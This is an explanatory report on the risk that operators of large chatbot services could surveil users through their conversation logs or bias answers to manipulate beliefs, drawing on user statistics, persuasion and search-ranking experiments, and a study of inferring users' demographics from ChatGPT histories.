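# Surveillance and manipulation by the operators of chatbots with hundreds of millions of users

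## What is the risk, and how large have chatbots become?

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within four years chatbots had become an everyday source of advice for more than a billion people. Users ask them about work, illness, money, family quarrels and politics, usually when they are alone. A few companies run the chatbots that most of these people use.

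The company that runs such a service, the operator, receives every question, normally keeps a record of the conversation, and decides how the chatbot answers. One company therefore holds a record of what a large part of the public has asked in private, and could search it for what people think, fear or plan. It could also bias everyone's answers towards a party, a product or a flattering view of its own conduct, and most users would have no easy way of noticing. Anyone who can direct the operator, such as a founder, a parent company or a state, shares these powers, and "owner" below means any of them.

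Having these powers is very different from using them. It is unclear how much operators would achieve if they did use them, and this depends partly on how the technology works.

### The parts of a chatbot service

A chatbot is built on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in a text and produces a likely continuation, one word or piece of a word at a time. A company first trains the model on an enormous body of writing, after which it will continue any text in any manner. In a later stage, post-training, the company turns the model into an assistant by giving it examples of good answers, scoring its attempts and adjusting it towards the ones that score well. This stage largely determines the chatbot's tone, what it refuses and how it handles contested subjects, but the company's control is imprecise. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot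 Claude, describes the process in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* as more art than science, closer to growing something than to building it.

The finished model keeps no record of anyone. Each time a user sends a message, the operator's software assembles one long text and feeds it to the model. Suppose a woman asks whether she should see a doctor about a lump under her arm. The text begins with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which users normally do not see. It may then include notes from a memory feature, which carries facts such as her age or number of children from one conversation to the next. The conversation so far and her question follow. The service may also search the web and add extracts from the pages it finds. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product at OpenAI,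 gave health and finance as subjects on which ChatGPT searches because the answer has to be current. The model writes its reply from all of this text, and the operator saves the question and reply in the conversation log.

Some operators also put a filter between the model and the user. Anthropic runs one that detects and blocks text related to biological weapons, and Amodei puts its cost at close to 5% of the cost of running some models. This use is benign, but it shows that an operator can afford to check its conversations automatically.

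The woman in the example wrote only one line of everything that goes into an answer, though she may also have a few settings, such as a switch for memory. The operator picks the model, writes the system prompt, decides what the memory feature keeps and chooses how the search works. Other people write the web pages, but the operator's software selects which pages reach the model. An operator that rents its model from another company has less control over the training but just as much over the rest.

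Changes to any of these parts can take effect for everyone on the same day. On 9 October 2026 Google removed two of its three Gemini models from free accounts, leaving only the lightest. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's help pages gave no reason. Users could see that the menu had shrunk, but they would not see a new sentence in a system prompt.

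### How many people use them

OpenAI counts weekly active users, meaning people who used ChatGPT at least once in a given week. The count includes users of the free version and the paid, business and education plans, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025). It was about 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million that October, according to TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). On 27 February 2026, eWEEK's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced 900 million.

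At the end of July, OpenAI wrote that its models reached more than one billion "active users", a phrase quoted by CTV News that is looser than "weekly active users". A month later, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the number at more than 1 billion weekly. By late September the company was citing 1.2 billion, or about one in seven people alive. Fry used the same number in November, as did Faisal (2026) in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* in December. Either growth has slowed sharply since the autumn or OpenAI has not updated its rounded figure.

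In August 2025, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and received more than 3 billion messages a day, or about 30 per user per week. Fry said in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search-like queries had reached a fifth of Google's volume.

In the table below, the figures for Gemini come from Alphabet's October results, as Rijo reports them, and those for Meta AI and Grok come from The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

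| Service | Operator | Latest company figure | Date | Who counts as a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 1.2 billion | late September 2026 onwards | Anyone active in a week, on free or paid plans |
| Gemini app | Google | over 1 billion | October 2026 | Anyone active in a month; excludes AI features in Google Search |
| Meta AI | Meta | 1 billion | May 2025 | Anyone active in a month, including inside WhatsApp and Instagram |
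| Grok | xAI | 117 million | March 2026 | Anyone active in a month; treatment of use inside the social network X unexplained |

These figures are not fully comparable. Google counts monthly users and OpenAI counts weekly users, so someone who opens a chatbot once in four weeks would be included in Google's figure but usually not in OpenAI's. Outside estimates for Gemini are also lower than Google's own. Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app, put Gemini at 662 million monthly users in May 2026, when Google was announcing 900 million. It put ChatGPT at 1.1 billion and Claude at about 245 million. Gemini comes with Android phones, so Sensor Tower might miss some real use there, or Google might be counting some very slight use. The published figures don't rule out either explanation. Google also has AI Mode, a chatbot-like form of search, which had passed a billion monthly users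 by July, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*.

Meta's figure is the weakest of the four because the company has published no new total in a year and a half. Veiga (2026) reports in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that Meta's apps together had 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026. Meta can show a chatbot to all of these users, but the figure doesn't measure how many people talk to it. Muse, the separate AI agent that Meta launched in August, had a little over 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada.

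The rows can't be added up, because many people use more than one service. The comparison also leaves out Chinese chatbots, the best known of which are DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao. Two companies receive most of what Americans type into chatbots. The measurement firm Comscore looked at seven assistants in the United States and estimated that ChatGPT received 50% of all prompts in June 2026 and Gemini 30%. ChatGPT's share had been 70% in January, so users do switch. Comscore did not publish its panel sizes, so the exact shares should be treated with some caution.

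### Where the concern comes from

People worried about manipulation by chatbots before the chatbots had so many users. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Louis Rosenberg of the company Unanimous AI presented a short paper, *The Manipulation Problem*, at a workshop on human-computer interaction. The paper argued that chatbots threatened "epistemic agency", meaning a person's control over their own beliefs (Rosenberg, 2023).

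Rosenberg's argument borrowed from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with feedback. A thermostat compares the temperature of a house with a target, turns the heat up or down, and measures again. A chatbot could similarly make a point, look for resistance in the user's reply, change its approach and try again, with the goal set by a third party such as a corporate sponsor or a government. Rosenberg conceded that this happens in ordinary conversation and that human salespeople do it routinely. But he argued that the platform would already have data on the user's interests and values, and would record which approach had worked: facts for one person, appeals to emotion or insecurity for another. He compared influence campaigns on social media to buckshot and conversational agents to heat-seeking missiles. He wanted regulators to stop platforms from "closing the loop", for instance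 by barring them from tracking users' emotions through voice or face.

The paper is a forecast and contains no experiment. Rosenberg cites DeepNash, a program that learned to bluff at the board game Stratego, but skill at hiding a game piece is poor evidence of skill at changing someone's mind about immigration. He also expected much of the danger to come from lifelike video characters that watch the user's pupils through a webcam, whereas the mass-market product of 2026 still relies largely on text and speech. According to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026), 63% of Gemini users talk to the app. Chatbots now commonly store facts about users too, though a record of someone's job is different from a record of what persuades them.

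Rosenberg had in mind a sponsor influencing one customer at a time. In his essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* dates to 26 January 2026, Amodei considers the risk from AI companies themselves. He lists those who might use AI to seize or entrench power, in order of severity: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is "somewhat awkward to say" in his position. The companies control data centres, train the strongest models and know best how to use them, and some have daily contact with "tens or hundreds of millions of users". They lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what an AI autocracy would need would be illegal, or at least look very suspicious, for them to build. But he thinks they could use their products to "brainwash" users,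 and that the public should watch for this.

Two other passages by Amodei bear on the same point, although they are about governments. In one, a powerful AI reads billions of conversations, gauges the public mood and lists people who disagree with the government, including those who never said so. Amodei supposes that the government would get the conversations by breaking into computer systems. A chatbot operator would not need to, because it already has a large store of such conversations on its own servers. In the other passage, an AI agent gets to know someone over years and uses that knowledge to shape all of the person's opinions. He expects this to be far more powerful than propaganda through TikTok.

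Amodei's warning about his own industry goes partly against his interest as Anthropic's chief executive. But Sensor Tower estimates that Claude's audience was less than a quarter of ChatGPT's, so Anthropic has less to lose from the warning than OpenAI would. He also uses the word "brainwash" in a forecast about models much stronger than those of early 2026. For the present, he points to "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions that take hold during long chatbot use, and to people's attachments to "AI girlfriends". These cases suggest that chatbots can affect some people powerfully, but they don't show that an operator could instill a chosen belief in millions of users. That fear rests mostly on what future models will be able to do in a single conversation, though an operator with a billion users would reach an enormous audience even if its model were only moderately persuasive.

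### Surveillance, persuasion, manipulation and how to measure them

Rosenberg's loop describes a patient teacher as well as a swindler, so it cannot by itself identify what makes manipulation wrong. The three words need separate definitions.

Surveillance is the systematic gathering or examination of information about people to know, predict or influence what they do. Keeping conversation logs becomes surveillance only when a person or a program examines them to learn about the users. This includes searches most people would welcome, such as one for users who are planning an attack.

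Persuasion is any attempt to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. A chatbot can persuade overtly, by openly arguing for a position, or covertly, by steering the user during a conversation about something else. For example, a user who asks for a dinner recipe might get one along with a remark meant to shift their view of farm subsidies. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting a weakness, so it would lose much of its force if they understood what was happening. Covert persuasion usually qualifies as manipulation, and overt persuasion can too, for example if the chatbot invents statistics.

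Researchers who test persuasion usually ask people to rate their agreement with a statement, and the rating scales differ from one experiment to the next. To compare results they divide the change by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely opinions in the group spread around the average:

effect in SD = (average rating with persuasion − average rating without it) ÷ standard deviation

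Suppose 1,000 people rate a proposed tax from 0 to 100. The average is 50 and the standard deviation (SD) is 20, so if the ratings follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them fall between 30 and 70. Half of the group then talks to a chatbot that argues for the tax. Afterward, the average is 52 in that half and still 50 in the other. The effect is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1 SD.

That is a tiny change for any one person, two points on a 100-point scale, but it can matter more in a vote. If everyone above 50 votes for the tax, a shift of 0.1 SD raises support from 50% to about 54%, because many people score close to 50. If the average had started at 30, the same shift would have raised support only from about 16% to 18%.

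## What does reach add to capability?

Even a strong argument changes nobody's vote if nobody hears it. The number of people a chatbot moves is the product of three factors:

people moved = users × share exposed × shift among those exposed

"Shift" here means the share of exposed people who change sides, for instance from opposing a tax to supporting it. Capability, meaning what the model can do in one conversation, mainly affects shift. Reach affects the other two factors, because it covers how many people use a service, how often, and in how many parts of their lives. A user who asks a chatbot about recipes, rent and losing a job gives the operator more opportunities to influence them than one who only wants help with spreadsheets.

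In an invented example, a highly persuasive chatbot has 200,000 users and changes the minds of 10% of those who see its message, while a weakly persuasive one has 500 million users and changes the minds of 0.1%. If every user sees the message, the first persuades 20,000 people and the second 500,000. The larger service would lose that advantage if only 4% of its users saw the message, because it would then persuade 20,000 people too.

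On present evidence, chatbot operators seem to differ much more in audience than in the persuasive skill of their models. ChatGPT's weekly audience is ten times Grok's monthly one. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) reports that the leading commercial models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and researchers have since tuned small models to be as persuasive as large ones. A future model could still be far more persuasive than its rivals. Some laws already set their thresholds by user numbers.

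### The price of an audience

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and then accepting or rejecting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues applied this idea to chatbots in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), which the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* published in 2026. They pointed out that most experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers pay people to sit through the conversation.

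In two experiments with more than 10,000 participants in total, chatbots won acceptance about as well as human campaigners did. In the first, a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. It raised support for such policies by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.35 for a three-minute video of a teacher making the case. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The second experiment used a newer model and three different issues, and the chatbot was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

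The researchers then tried to reach people outside the laboratory by spending $199.74 on Meta advertisements that invited them to talk to a chatbot. This led to 55 conversations, at $3.63 each plus about five cents to run the model. The researchers assumed that each conversation would work as well as in the experiment, where support was still about 5 percentage points higher after five weeks. Persuading one voter would therefore cost $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74. Offering people a dollar to take part lowered the cost to $53, and recruiting through Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants, lowered it to $48.

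Chen and colleagues estimated that conventional YouTube advertising costs $100 per persuaded voter, far more than the chatbot, but their assumptions favored the chatbot. They had asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's experimental effect would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the 1% for advertisements and assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect. With the experts' median, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot.

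Almost 99% of the $3.68 spent on each chatbot conversation went to getting people's attention through advertising. An operator already has its users' attention, so it would spend only about five cents a conversation, or about $1 per persuaded voter at the same success rate. That estimate is too optimistic for most users, because the people who clicked on the advertisement had agreed to discuss politics, unlike someone asking for a recipe.

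An outsider would also soon run out of people willing to talk to its chatbot. The advertisement that offered a dollar reached 8,253 people, 73 of whom wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. By the paper's estimate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes. Mainly for this reason, the researchers concluded that chatbots did not yet threaten democracies much more than existing campaign methods do.

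That conclusion is reasonable for a campaign or a foreign government that has to build an audience from nothing, but it fits operators less well. Fewer than 1% of the people who saw the advertisement held a real conversation. By contrast, Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44% of American adults said in February 2026 that they used ChatGPT. Use varied by age, from 61% of adults under 30 to 19% of those aged 65 or over.

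A good model is much easier to obtain than an audience. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a chatbot built for an experiment, with web search, voice and a phone app. It ran on models from DeepSeek and Anthropic that anyone can rent. To get users, the researchers had to recruit registered voters by email and pay them to hold at least ten conversations a week, and they ended up with 3,160 participants. Some developers, including DeepSeek, also let anyone download their models, but downloading a model does not provide an audience like ChatGPT's.

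Even a company with billions of customers can find it hard to turn them into chatbot users. Only an estimated 0.6% of American AI users do most of their chatbot tasks with Meta AI, compared with 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini, according to a survey of 1,999 people in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026).

### Advantages that grow with the audience

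A large operator can push hundreds of millions of people in the same direction. If a thousand small chatbots each had a political slant, many of the slants would cancel out, but nothing would offset a slant added to the system prompt of a service with a billion users. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, make a similar argument about Google, which they say handles about 92% of searches outside mainland China. A candidate can answer a rival's television advertisement with another advertisement, but cannot answer a search ranking. The argument is weaker for chatbots, since even ChatGPT received only about half of American prompts in June 2026.

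A large user base also helps an operator learn what works. Suppose a new instruction to the chatbot persuades one user in a thousand. A researcher with a few thousand participants could not reliably detect an effect that small. An operator could use the instruction in conversations with ten million users, withhold it from another ten million, and compare the logs. Rosenberg imagined a chatbot that adjusts its approach to one person during a conversation. An operator could do the same across its whole audience, keeping the wording that worked and testing again. It would still need a way to measure success, and a log may show what someone asked next but not how they voted.

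Users also arrive with some trust in the service. In Zou's survey, 54% of people who knew of ChatGPT but did not use it ranked it among their three most trusted chatbots, compared with 78% of its users. For Claude the figures were 41% and 76%. Zou concludes that people come to trust a chatbot by using it, but they may also choose one they already trusted, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations. Velez and colleagues followed a group of people through four weeks of ordinary use of a new chatbot and found that their trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. They found no clear evidence that users who trusted the chatbot more were easier to persuade.

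### Facebook's voting experiment

The best-known test of a tiny effect on a huge audience is reported in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012). On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, the researchers randomly divided the adult American users who visited Facebook into three groups. About 60 million saw a message at the top of their news feed encouraging them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of people who had clicked it, and photographs of up to six friends who had. Another 611,000 saw the message without the photographs, and 613,000 saw no message. The team, which included two Facebook employees, then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

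Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the photographs than among those who saw nothing. Across 60 million people, that difference would be more than 230,000 votes, but the researchers estimated about 60,000 because they counted no effect among users they could not match to a voting record. They estimated that the message produced another 280,000 votes among close friends of people who had seen it, for a total of 340,000, or 0.14% of the voting-age population.

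The smaller number is more reliable. The 0.39-point estimate has a standard error of 0.17, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.72 points. The estimate for friends depends on a definition of "close" that the researchers call arbitrary. It is also only 0.22 points of turnout for each close friend who saw the message, and chance alone could have produced about 0.17.

Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017). Turnout was 74.08% among people assigned to the messages and 73.91% among those assigned to none, a gap that could have been chance. After adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010, they found an effect of 0.24 percentage points, which was just statistically significant. This effect was smaller than in the original experiment, but the estimated number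 of people moved directly rose from 60,000 to 90,000 because Facebook had more users.

Facebook reminded people to vote, which is easier than changing whom they vote for, and it showed the message to supporters of every party. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain warned that a platform could send such reminders only to supporters of one candidate. The platform would first have to identify those supporters, which a chatbot's operator might be able to do from its chat logs.

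The comparison is also limited because Facebook could use photographs to show people what their friends had done, while someone talking to a chatbot is usually alone with it. Without the photographs, the message had an estimated effect of zero, although that group was small enough that the experiment could have missed an effect of half a point. Reach multiplies whatever effect a message has, so a larger audience makes no difference if the message has no effect on anyone.

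### The search-ranking experiments

Search engines are a closer precedent because people use them, like chatbots, to get answers to their own questions. *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME) and Its Possible Impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 people described as undecided voters. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates, said how they would vote, researched the candidates on an imitation search engine and then said again how they would vote. In the first four experiments, everyone could open the same 30 web pages. Some people saw pages favouring one candidate at the top of the results, others saw pages favouring the opponent at the top, and a control group saw a balanced order.

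Those four experiments asked Americans about the 2010 Australian election, about which most of them knew almost nothing. The fifth took place in India during the 2014 national election, with 2,150 people who had not yet voted. Epstein and Robertson reported their results as "vote manipulation power", the percentage increase in the number of people choosing whichever candidate their ranking favoured. It was between 37% and 63% in the American experiments and 10.6% in India. The full paper, which Epstein (2023) included in testimony to the US Senate, gives the votes behind these percentages:

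| Candidate favoured in India | People in the group | Votes before searching | Votes after searching | Gain as share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahul Gandhi | 709 | 115 | 144 | 4.1% |
| Arvind Kejriwal | 688 | 183 | 199 | 2.3% |
| Narendra Modi | 753 | 430 | 462 | 4.2% |

The three candidates together gained 77 votes on a starting total of 728, which gives the 10.6% figure. The computer scientist Katharina Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objected that this adds up manipulations in favour of three rivals, when a real search engine would favour one. She reads the Indian result as a shift of 2% to 4% of voters. The raw votes are consistent with her reading. The American figures are also smaller as a share of all participants. In the large online experiment, the reported 37.1% was a net gain of 260 votes among 1,400 people, or about 19%. For a two-way race that starts level, the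 original measure fairly estimates the change in the winning margin, but it is roughly double the share of people who changed sides.

Zweig also traced two figures that Epstein often quotes. The claim that rankings can shift 20% of undecided voters comes from an experiment in India, where the researchers calculated the figure after removing 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. They argued that a real search engine would learn not to show such people a biased ranking, but they identified these people only after seeing how they had voted. The 80% figure is for moderate Republicans in one of the American experiments. The researchers had compared many small groups, and some were bound to show a large effect by chance.

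A shift of 2% to 4% would still matter in a close race. Only 0.5% of the Indian participants showed any sign of noticing the bias, but the researchers had asked only whether anything about the rankings bothered people, so they probably missed some who noticed. They measured votes minutes after a single search and conceded that the effect might fade.

The shift also depends heavily on the subject. Epstein and Li later screened out people with strong opinions and tested rankings on three issues. When the issue was artificial intelligence, the number of people who held the favoured view rose from 124 to 155 out of 246, a gain of about 13 percentage points. Prior knowledge probably explains the difference from the Indian result, since an operator would have more influence over questions that people have barely considered than over a choice between famous politicians.

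Epstein went well beyond the results when he wrote in ProMarket that Google has probably been deciding "upwards of 25 percent" of the world's national elections. About a quarter of national elections have margins under 3%, so a biased ranking might in principle decide many of them. But the experiments contain no evidence that Google favoured a candidate in any of them.

Chatbots might be more persuasive than search engines because they give one composed answer instead of a list. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* tested something in between, a box with a direct answer above a biased list of search results. The box raised vote manipulation power from 44.1% to 48.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people who saw the box opened fewer pages, 3.4 on average compared with 4.3 for those who didn't, so direct answers may matter partly because people check less.

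### Can users leave?

An operator keeps its reach only while its users stay, and they have plenty of alternatives. In the *Beyond Benchmarks* survey (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), 82% of respondents used two or more models, and the researchers describe switching as very easy. They recruited mainly through technology forums, and most respondents used chatbots every day. In Zou's sample, which is closer to the general public, four in five users had tried a second assistant, but only 43% relied on different assistants for different tasks.

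People who try a second chatbot usually keep using the first. The analytics firm Apptopia (2026) compared the time people spent in their usual app during the 30 days before and after they downloaded a rival. That time rose in every pairing except ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, whose time in ChatGPT fell by 13.5%. ChatGPT's share of the world's chatbot users had fallen to 46.4% by the end of May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* (2026), but it still had 1.1 billion monthly users, and its rivals had grown without shrinking its audience much. TechRadar (2026) reported that a boycott campaign called QuitGPT made ChatGPT somewhat less popular in the spring, though a surge of interest in Claude was already fading by April.

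Stored memories may keep some people from switching chatbots. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that someone who has told a chatbot about years of worries and habits will find it psychologically hard to start again elsewhere. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), an interview study, one participant stayed with Gemini for his hobbies because its memory already included that he was "crazy about birds". But this obstacle may not be very hard to overcome. Velez and colleagues asked participants to have their old chatbot write a summary of them, then passed it to the new one.

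Switching chatbots protects people from manipulation only if they suspect it. Several participants in *One Is Not Enough* checked important facts with a second chatbot. This could expose a false statement by the first, but would be much less likely to reveal that it had left out an argument. Using several services is hardly a defence against surveillance, since it gives more companies a record of the user. Old conversations also do not automatically leave a service when the user does.

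The users' choice of subject is a stronger check. An operator can put a political instruction in front of every conversation, but in most conversations the chatbot has no natural place to use it. Anthropic examined 250,000 American conversations with Claude from a single week in September 2026, and only 0.51% concerned elections or voting. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, four in ten users whose chatbot had a hidden political instruction never saw the argument. An operator with a billion users may therefore have a much smaller audience for any one message. The operator could have the chatbot raise the subject unprompted, but users would then be more likely to notice.

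Capability can partly make up for a lack of reach. Amodei expects the computers used to train a powerful model to be able to run millions of copies of it. Someone without a chatbot service could use those copies to start conversations with strangers on social networks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that flooding social media might be cheaper than the methods they tested. The copies would still have to win people's attention, and the networks could block them.

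An operator needs capability to use its reach for surveillance. No staff could read the billions of messages that ChatGPT receives every day, but a model can. Simple sorting doesn't require a very strong model. Velez and colleagues, for example, used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, to judge whether their chatbot's political remarks sounded natural. Inferring things a user has never mentioned is harder, and a more capable model could infer more from the same logs.

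## What can an operator learn from conversations?

The woman who asked a chatbot whether to see a doctor about a lump under her arm gave its operator only one sentence. To learn more, the operator has to keep the sentence, connect it with her name and everything else she has typed, infer what she left unsaid, and pick her out from hundreds of millions of other users. Operators already routinely keep and connect chats. The last two steps depend on what a language model can do with the text, and the evidence on that is more mixed.

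### What the operator holds

According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects prompts, files, pictures and recordings, along with the user's name, date of birth, payment details and IP address, which gives a rough location. Users can also connect services such as email and file storage to ChatGPT, and the policy treats data from these as user content. Someone who connects a phone's address book gives OpenAI details of people who may never have used ChatGPT. Advertisers may also give OpenAI information about purchases.

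Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found that 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts. Nearly half had still discussed their health with a chatbot, and over a third had discussed their personal finances.

OpenAI normally keeps a chat until the user deletes it and then removes it within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal reasons. It may also keep text that it has already separated from the account. Until a chat is removed or separated, the account links it to the user's other chats. The operator often has the user's name and card number too, while a researcher who finds an anonymous log has to guess who wrote it.

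Memory makes the record easier to use, because it condenses earlier chats into a few facts. In May 2025 the programmer Simon Willison gave ChatGPT a photograph of his dog and asked it to dress the dog in a pelican costume. ChatGPT also added a large, unrequested sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he lives. He blamed ChatGPT's new use of his chat history.

### Why a model removes the limit of human readers

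A company can store far more conversations than its staff can read. A person who read one message every ten seconds would get through 2,880 in eight hours. At that rate, reading every message ChatGPT received on one day in August 2025 would have taken more than a million people.

Keyword searches are the traditional solution to this problem, but they are crude. A search for "lump" finds people with lumpy cake batter and misses a woman who writes that there is something hard near her armpit. A language model can instead check every conversation, in any major language, against a plain question such as "Does this person seem to fear a serious illness?" or "Is this person angry with the government?" To look for something else, the operator only has to rewrite the question. Running the model on every conversation would not cost much, judging by Anthropic's filter for text about biological weapons.

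Errors are a bigger obstacle than cost when the operator is looking for something rare. Suppose 1,000 users in a million are planning to join a strike, and a program finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 900 people who are planning to strike and 9,990 who are not, so about nine in ten of those flagged are mistakes. But the operator has narrowed a million people to about 11,000, and can give their conversations to a stronger model or even to human readers.

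Operators already use models to classify conversations for research. In aggregate usage analysis, a model labels each conversation by subject, software counts the labels, and the company publishes only the totals. Anthropic counted conversations about elections this way. OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to analyse how people use its services with data that no longer identifies them, and *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by Chatterji and colleagues, reports such an analysis.

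These studies are useful to the public, and a percentage doesn't expose anyone. But surveillance would require the same labelling. If the operator kept an account number next to each label, the software could list users instead of calculating a percentage. The main safeguard is company policy. OpenAI promises not to try to re-identify such data unless the law requires it.

Totals across many conversations can also be valuable in themselves. An operator whose users include a large share of a country's adults might see fear of layoffs rising in one region before any pollster did. This advantage comes from having so many users, since even a much better model could not find the trend in the chats of a few thousand people.

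### Working out what users never said

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) is the most detailed test of what can be inferred from real chats. The researchers paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories and state their age, gender and country. The donors had written 1.24 million messages, and 1,057 donors had histories long enough to use for inference.

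Zaman and Garimella first measured how much people disclose openly. By their count, 34.5% of the messages contained personal information, and the median user had disclosed some within the first 14% of their history. A quarter of those messages were about work or education, 19% about lifestyle and habits, 12% about mood or personality, and only 1.5% about political views.

The 34.5% figure probably overstates what people knowingly reveal. A language model did the labelling, with instructions to assume that users were asking about themselves unless they clearly said otherwise. Under that rule, a student's question about diabetes for a biology class could count as a disclosure about health.

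The researchers then deleted messages in which people openly identified themselves with phrases like "as a single mother" or "I am 25". They gave the rest to Llama 3.3, a model that anyone can download, and asked it to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket.

They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall. For women, precision is the share of users labelled "female" who were women, and recall is the share of women in the study whom the model labelled "female".

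F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision for women was 0.76 and recall was 0.50, which gives an F1 score of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score for men was 0.84. Weighting the two scores by group size (697 men and 360 women) gives an overall F1 score of 0.76.

| Attribute | Always guessing the most common group | Simpler statistical model | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
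| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The language model was much better than the simpler model at inferring country, somewhat better at inferring gender, and about equally good at inferring age.

The result for country is less impressive than it looks, because the deletion step covered age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, but not where people lived. In their introduction, Zaman and Garimella describe removing named entities such as places, but according to their methods section they did this only to measure disclosure, and only in English. A question about renting a flat in Lagos may therefore have stayed in the data. Most Brazilians could also be identified because they wrote in Portuguese.

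The model also made many errors. It correctly identified only half of the 360 women and labelled 165 of them as men. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in that age group. It missed a quarter of the Nigerians and almost half of the Pakistanis. When it named a country outside the study, it chose the United States or Britain in 113 of 124 cases. Its precision for India implies that it also wrongly placed about 60 people there.

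These mistakes followed a pattern. Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of the model's written explanations and found four recurring stereotypes. The model associated technical subjects with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans, and modern interests with young people. It could therefore be wrong in several ways about a woman in Karachi who writes software.

The stereotypes also make the model look quicker than it is, because a model that starts by guessing "male" is right about men at once, whether or not it has learned anything. For half of the men whose gender it got right and kept right, 5% of their messages was enough. Women took longer, with an average of 37% of their messages compared with 21% for men.

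An operator would gain little from the study's best result, because it can already estimate a user's country from an IP address and may have their date of birth. It would learn more from inferring income, religion or politics. The study tested these inferences on 212 of the Indian donors, who had also shared their Google searches and their YouTube searches and viewing histories. The table shows the weighted F1 for each source.

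| Source | Age bracket | Gender | Religion | Education | Monthly income | Vote in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Google searches | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| YouTube searches | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| YouTube viewing | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

ChatGPT histories were the best source for age, education and voting, and searches were better for the other three. Scores for gender were high partly because 174 of the 212 donors were men. A program that labeled every donor a man would have scored 0.74.

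Chat logs seem to be about as revealing as the search and viewing records that advertisers have used for years, at least for these attributes. The voting result matters most for political uses, but it was weak. There were only three possible answers (the ruling party, the main opposition and anyone else), and 0.52 is too low to identify an individual's vote with any confidence. Such predictions could still help an operator direct a message at a group that leans one way. Google, which runs Gemini, Google Search and YouTube, could in principle combine all three kinds of record, but the study did not test this.

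A better model would probably score higher. On a sample of 100 users, the smallest model that Zaman and Garimella tried got 68% of countries and 38% of age brackets right, compared with 83% and 51% for Llama 3.3, which was well behind the leading models of 2026. The researchers note that a commercial model might refuse the task, but an operator could train its own model not to refuse. The sample also limits what can be concluded, because the donors came from an online marketplace for small paid jobs and were younger, more technical and more fluent in English than most people in their countries.

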